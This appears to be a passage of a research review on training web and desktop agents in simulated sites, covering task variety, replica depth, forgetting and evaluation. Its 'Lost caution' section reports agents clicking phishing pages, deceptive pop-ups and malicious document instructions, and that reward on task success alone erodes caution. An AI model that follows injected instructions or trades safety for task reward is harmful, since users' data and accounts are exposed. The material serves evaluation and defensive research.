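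Bai and colleagues tested the effect of task variety in WebGym by removing half of the subject categories, which left 53% of the tasks. The best success rate on unseen websites fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. They argue that repetition can't explain the loss, because the agent made only 36,000 attempts and about 150,000 tasks remained. But both runs favoured hard tasks, which are scarce. The agent would have practised each hard task about once in the full set and twice in the reduced one, by a rough calculation from the sampling ratios. Some of the loss may therefore come from the overfitting that the team saw when hard tasks repeated.

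The CUA-Gym team fine-tuned a model on successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three settings:

| Setting | Environments | Trajectories | Per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Middle | 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

With the amount of data fixed, going from 10 to 80 environments modestly improved results on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the data across the 80 environments improved them substantially more. The statement in the section on environments that variety helped more than volume is therefore wrong for this experiment. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data can't substitute for variety, but they did not test this by training on 6,000 trajectories from the 10 environments.

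Their reinforcement learning runs also benefited from more data. Of three runs with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, the largest scored highest on OSWorld-Verified and showed no sign of levelling off. The extra data, though, consisted of new tasks rather than more solutions to the same ones.

Together, the experiments suggest adding sites once a model has practised heavily on the ones it has. In CUA-Gym's middle setting, with 38 trajectories per environment, more data from the same environments still helps a lot. Echoverse had far more, averaging about 530 per environment at the 6,400-trajectory mark.

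### Practising one control in many forms

Variety can also mean many versions of a single control. Echoverse's date-picker collection has 100 practice pages with six basic types of picker. The test adds ten types that never appear in training, such as scroll wheels, calendar heatmaps and fiscal-quarter selectors. A second collection does the same for search filters. Pandya and colleagues trained separate models on one collection or both:

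| Test | Starting model | Date pickers only | Filters only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, familiar types | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
| Date pickers, new types | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Filters, familiar types | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Filters, new types | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Training on date pickers raised the score on new types of date pickers by 20.0 points, and training on filters alone raised it by 16.7 points. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something the two collections share, perhaps setting a control precisely and checking the result. The model trained on both also rose from 29.5% to 34.3% on Online-Mind2Web.

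Adding the ten full applications to the training didn't improve this skill further. The model trained on all twelve environments scored 52.0% on new date pickers, slightly below the 57.3% scored by the model trained on only the two collections.

### Habits learned from an easy imitation

Amazon AGI Lab warns that an agent trained in an environment that is too simple, such as one with fake buttons that do nothing, learns a "happy path" and fails as soon as it encounters the noise of a real site.

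Pandya and colleagues define a deep replica by the work it supports. Its controls, permissions and errors have to follow the real product's logic, messages have to appear for their recipients, and early choices have to limit what is possible later. A replica can be deep without features that no task needs, but a hotel site that can't set a guest count is shallow, however many pages it has.

The main evidence that shallow practice can do harm is Pandya and colleagues' comparison on Allrecipes and Hugging Face, described in the section on selecting tasks. On the live Allrecipes site, shallow practice lowered the agent's score by five points, while deep practice raised it by five. The agent trained on deep replicas also repeated itself less, and it ran out of steps on 9 of 37 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15. Pandya and colleagues believe that shallow sites let agents take unnecessary steps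 and repeat actions that have no effect, because nothing on the site penalises these habits.

The test was small, and the two training sets differed in their tasks as well as their sites. To find out whether the site or the tasks matter more, researchers could train two agents on the same deep replica, one on short, self-contained tasks and the other on tasks with dependent steps.

During CUA-Gym's reinforcement learning, the smaller model began to issue several actions in one response, such as opening a menu, choosing "Export" and selecting a file format. This behavior could be useful or fragile. It shortened the model's trajectories by 33% to 45% with no loss of success. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the step limit on each task, since attempts that finished within the limit received more reward than those that ran out of steps. The model generally kept actions separate when the next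 one depended on a network response.

However, the mock applications don't imitate network delays, rate limits, login procedures or rare server failures. An agent trained only on fast pages might send its second click before a slow page has loaded. The WebArena gains show that any such habit doesn't ruin performance on other self-hosted sites, but a test with deliberate delays would be more informative.

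### Why simulated search may transfer better

Agents that only search for information seem to lose little by training in a simulation. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained research agents to answer questions by repeatedly querying a search engine. One agent trained with live web search, and another trained in a simulation that searched a local collection of documents. On the live web, the untrained model scored 27.5%, the agent trained on live search 35.4%, and the agent trained in simulation 38.2%. Simulation also cut the cost of searching from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait per rollout from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

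*SearchGym* also reports strong transfer from simulated to real search. Its developers generated a network of facts and a set of matching documents, so that the documents contain an answer to every training question.

Search is easier to simulate than a whole website. The agent sends a line of text and receives text back, in nearly the same form whether the documents are local or online. In DR Tulu 2, the documents include real web pages, which the system downloaded once after predicting what an agent would search for. Reading them changes nothing, so the simulation doesn't need to track bookings or permissions. An agent that operates a site must also handle its layout, controls and timing, and a small fault in any of these can make a task impossible, as the fault in EchoStay's guest-count control did.

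Even for search, the simulation has to be good. Chen and colleagues note that earlier projects found a gap between simulated and live search. Using the same training questions, they got better results with their expanded collection than with a fixed one such as Wikipedia. They also found that agents trained with a weaker local search tool were more accurate on the live web than those trained with a stronger one, because they learned to keep searching.

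Chae and colleagues expect the gap to be small for whole websites too, if the copy reproduces the site's functions and the way its data change. Nobody has tested this as directly as Chen and colleagues did for search. Such a test would involve training one agent on a real site and another on its replica, with the same tasks and verifier. Training on the real site is unsafe when the tasks change private data, but a developer who owns a real application could use a private test installation of it instead.

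### Lost reasoning and knowledge

Amazon AGI Lab also warns that reasoning can degrade if training concentrates on narrow patterns. It recommends continuing to mix reasoning examples into the training data, and giving the model written criticism of its failures when a single number isn't enough to identify what went wrong.

The lab doesn't report how much reasoning its agents lost, but it found that training a model on mathematics and programming examples, with no web tasks, improved the model's results on the lab's own web tests. In one example, the model without this training scrolled repeatedly and gave up, while the model with it worked out that customer reviews were probably under "Marketing" and then "User Content".

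Measurements of lost ability come mostly from related kinds of agent, because the main results of Echoverse, CUA-Gym, WebGym and VeriEnv cover only web and desktop tasks. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on several collections of tool-use examples and gave each version five standard tests of common sense, science, general knowledge and mathematics. Some scores rose, including those for logical reasoning, and others fell. The version trained on the paper's own collection scored highest on every test. The paper attributes this to the collection's varied and complex interactions, though the collections probably differed in other ways too.

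An agent can also forget how to solve tasks from its own training domain. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter search agent with GRPO for 500 updates and tested a saved copy after every five. Even the best copy failed many tasks that other copies solved, and the number of such tasks grew as training continued. This happened in all five domains tested.

This overstates how much the agent forgot, because some of those successes were probably luck. If each of 100 copies independently had a 2% chance of solving a task, there would be an 87% chance that at least one solved it, even though none could do it reliably. A better measure would count only tasks that several consecutive copies solved and later ones failed.

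Xi and colleagues found less forgetting. A model they trained in one environment after another learned the new ones and kept most of its skill in the old ones. Training on a mixture of environments gave the best overall balance.

Mixing data can lower a model's performance if the examples don't suit it. Chae and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on two existing sets of web trajectories for comparison with their own. The model's score on WebArena-Lite fell from 7.9% to 6.1% after training on one set, which combines many datasets, and to 3.6% after training on the other. They report that the combined set made it harder for the model to reason coherently and write actions in the expected format. The drops are three and seven of the 165 tasks, so only the second is large enough to take seriously.

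### Lost caution

An agent that goes through a fake login page to finish its task can receive full reward from a verifier that checks only the result. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Task Completion* that training on task success alone made desktop agents more capable but didn't teach them to avoid attacks reliably.

The team took ordinary tasks and added a hazard to each, such as a deceptive pop-up, a phishing page or malicious instructions in a document. An agent could still complete each task without touching the hazard. The team then fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on three kinds of trajectory: ordinary successes, successes that avoided a hazard, and refusals of harmful requests. The refusals accounted for most of the improvement in avoiding attacks, while the successes that avoided a hazard helped the model stay useful.

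Next, they trained the model with GRPO on ordinary tasks only. Its success rate on OSWorld rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and the share of attacks it avoided on OS-BLIND, a test of harmless requests in risky situations, fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Reinforcement learning on task success reduced the model's caution only slightly in this case, but the model had just received explicit safety training. The result doesn't show what would happen to a model without that training, or in a much longer run.

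The share of attacks avoided can mislead on its own, because an agent too weak to finish a harmful action also counts as avoiding the attack. It should be reported with the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks.

### A test protocol

A developer should run the starting model and the trained model on the same tasks, with the same browser service, step limit and judge. If the sites are live, both models should be run during the same days. Six kinds of test cover the failures described so far.

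WebGym's stricter method keeps the test websites unseen by removing every training task on them. If only duplicate tasks are removed, the agent may still have practised other tasks on the same sites.

An agent trained to look things up should also be tested on tasks that change data, on a replica if necessary. The developer can hold back whole categories of task for testing, such as cancellations or bookings for several people, as Echoverse does with types of date picker.

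*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes a tool that adds faults to existing benchmarks. It intercepts traffic between the agent's browser and the website and changes selected responses. The developer chooses which fault occurs, on which page, and how often, without altering the agent or the benchmark. One fault delays a page by ten seconds and then shows a connection error. Another returns a server error, and a third delays the page's scripts so that buttons are missing or don't work.

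The team tested agents based on GPT-4o on WebArena, on WebVoyager and on REAL, a set of replicas of popular sites:

| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, agent told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, agent told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

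On WebVoyager, telling the model to refresh the page after an error restored almost the whole score, so the model could recover from a network error but didn't do so unprompted. On REAL, the same instruction didn't help with network errors.

Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up offering free bitcoin. GPT-4o clicked it in 109 of 112 tasks, and the lowest count among the three models tested was 97. These models are now old and had no special web training, so the figures don't describe current agents. The test is still useful for comparing a model before and after training.

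The developer should repeat tests that the starting model passed, including tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions, and refusing harmful requests. A few tests of unrelated tool use would catch losses like the drop on WebShop after training on BabyAI.

**Side effects.** A developer can count the extra database changes that Echoverse's check ignores, without changing the reward, and compare the average per successful attempt before and after training. Because some extra changes are normal, a rise matters more than the number itself. To catch harm that the agent later undoes, Kang and colleagues check for hazards after every action, and define a score that is the product of two parts:

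score = task completed × no hazard triggered at any step

The second part is 1 or 0, so one forbidden action cancels the whole score even if the agent repairs the damage afterwards.

The judge used in testing needs to have different weaknesses from the one used in training, as does the second verifier described in the section on reward hacking. On live sites, the test judge could be a model from another developer, with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

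For each test, the developer should count tasks gained and tasks lost. Suppose the trained model solves 40 of 300 tasks that the starting model failed, and fails 20 that it had solved. The gain is 20 tasks, or 6.7 points. If *g* is the number gained, *l* the number lost and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error of the gain is

√(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

which gives about 2.6 points here. The improvement is probably real, but the 20 lost tasks deserve a look. If most of them involve the same control or the same kind of site, training may have damaged a particular skill. Running each task several times helps separate real losses from luck.

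### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

As the section on environments noted, a hosted browser service can raise a score more than training does. The full results from Pandya and colleagues show this on both live benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Connection | Starting model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Hosted service | 66.5% | 71.5% | 5.0 |
| WebVoyager | Data centre | 50.9% | 55.6% | 4.7 |
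| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted service | 40.5% | 43.4% | 2.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Data centre | 29.5% | 37.2% | 7.7 |

The untrained model with the hosted service beat the trained model without it on both benchmarks. The connection can also change the apparent benefit of training. On Online-Mind2Web, that benefit was more than twice as large when the model was run from the data centre. A paper that reported only one of these conditions could therefore give a different impression of the model than a paper that reported the other.

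Research teams also leave out different tasks. Chae and colleagues dropped 80 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks because the sites blocked their agents. An agent that solved 90 of the remaining 220 would score 40.9%, or 30.0% if the blocked tasks counted as failures. Either choice is reasonable, since the first score measures skill on pages the agent can open and the second is closer to what a user would experience.

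Step limits also differ. Echoverse's tests allow 100 actions, while OpenWebRL's official results use a limit of 30 steps. Judges vary widely in how many failed attempts they mark as successful, and a live site's pages may change between March and June.

WebGym's reported 42.9% is the highest point on a smoothed curve of test results during training. Picking the version of an agent that scores best on the test tasks tends to favour a lucky one. To avoid this, the version could be chosen on a separate set of tasks and the test set used only once, at the end.

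An agent's improvement over its starting model, with both scores taken from the same paper, is more informative than its final score, though it also depends on how strong the starting model was and how much room it had to improve. Comparing agents from different projects requires running them under the same conditions.
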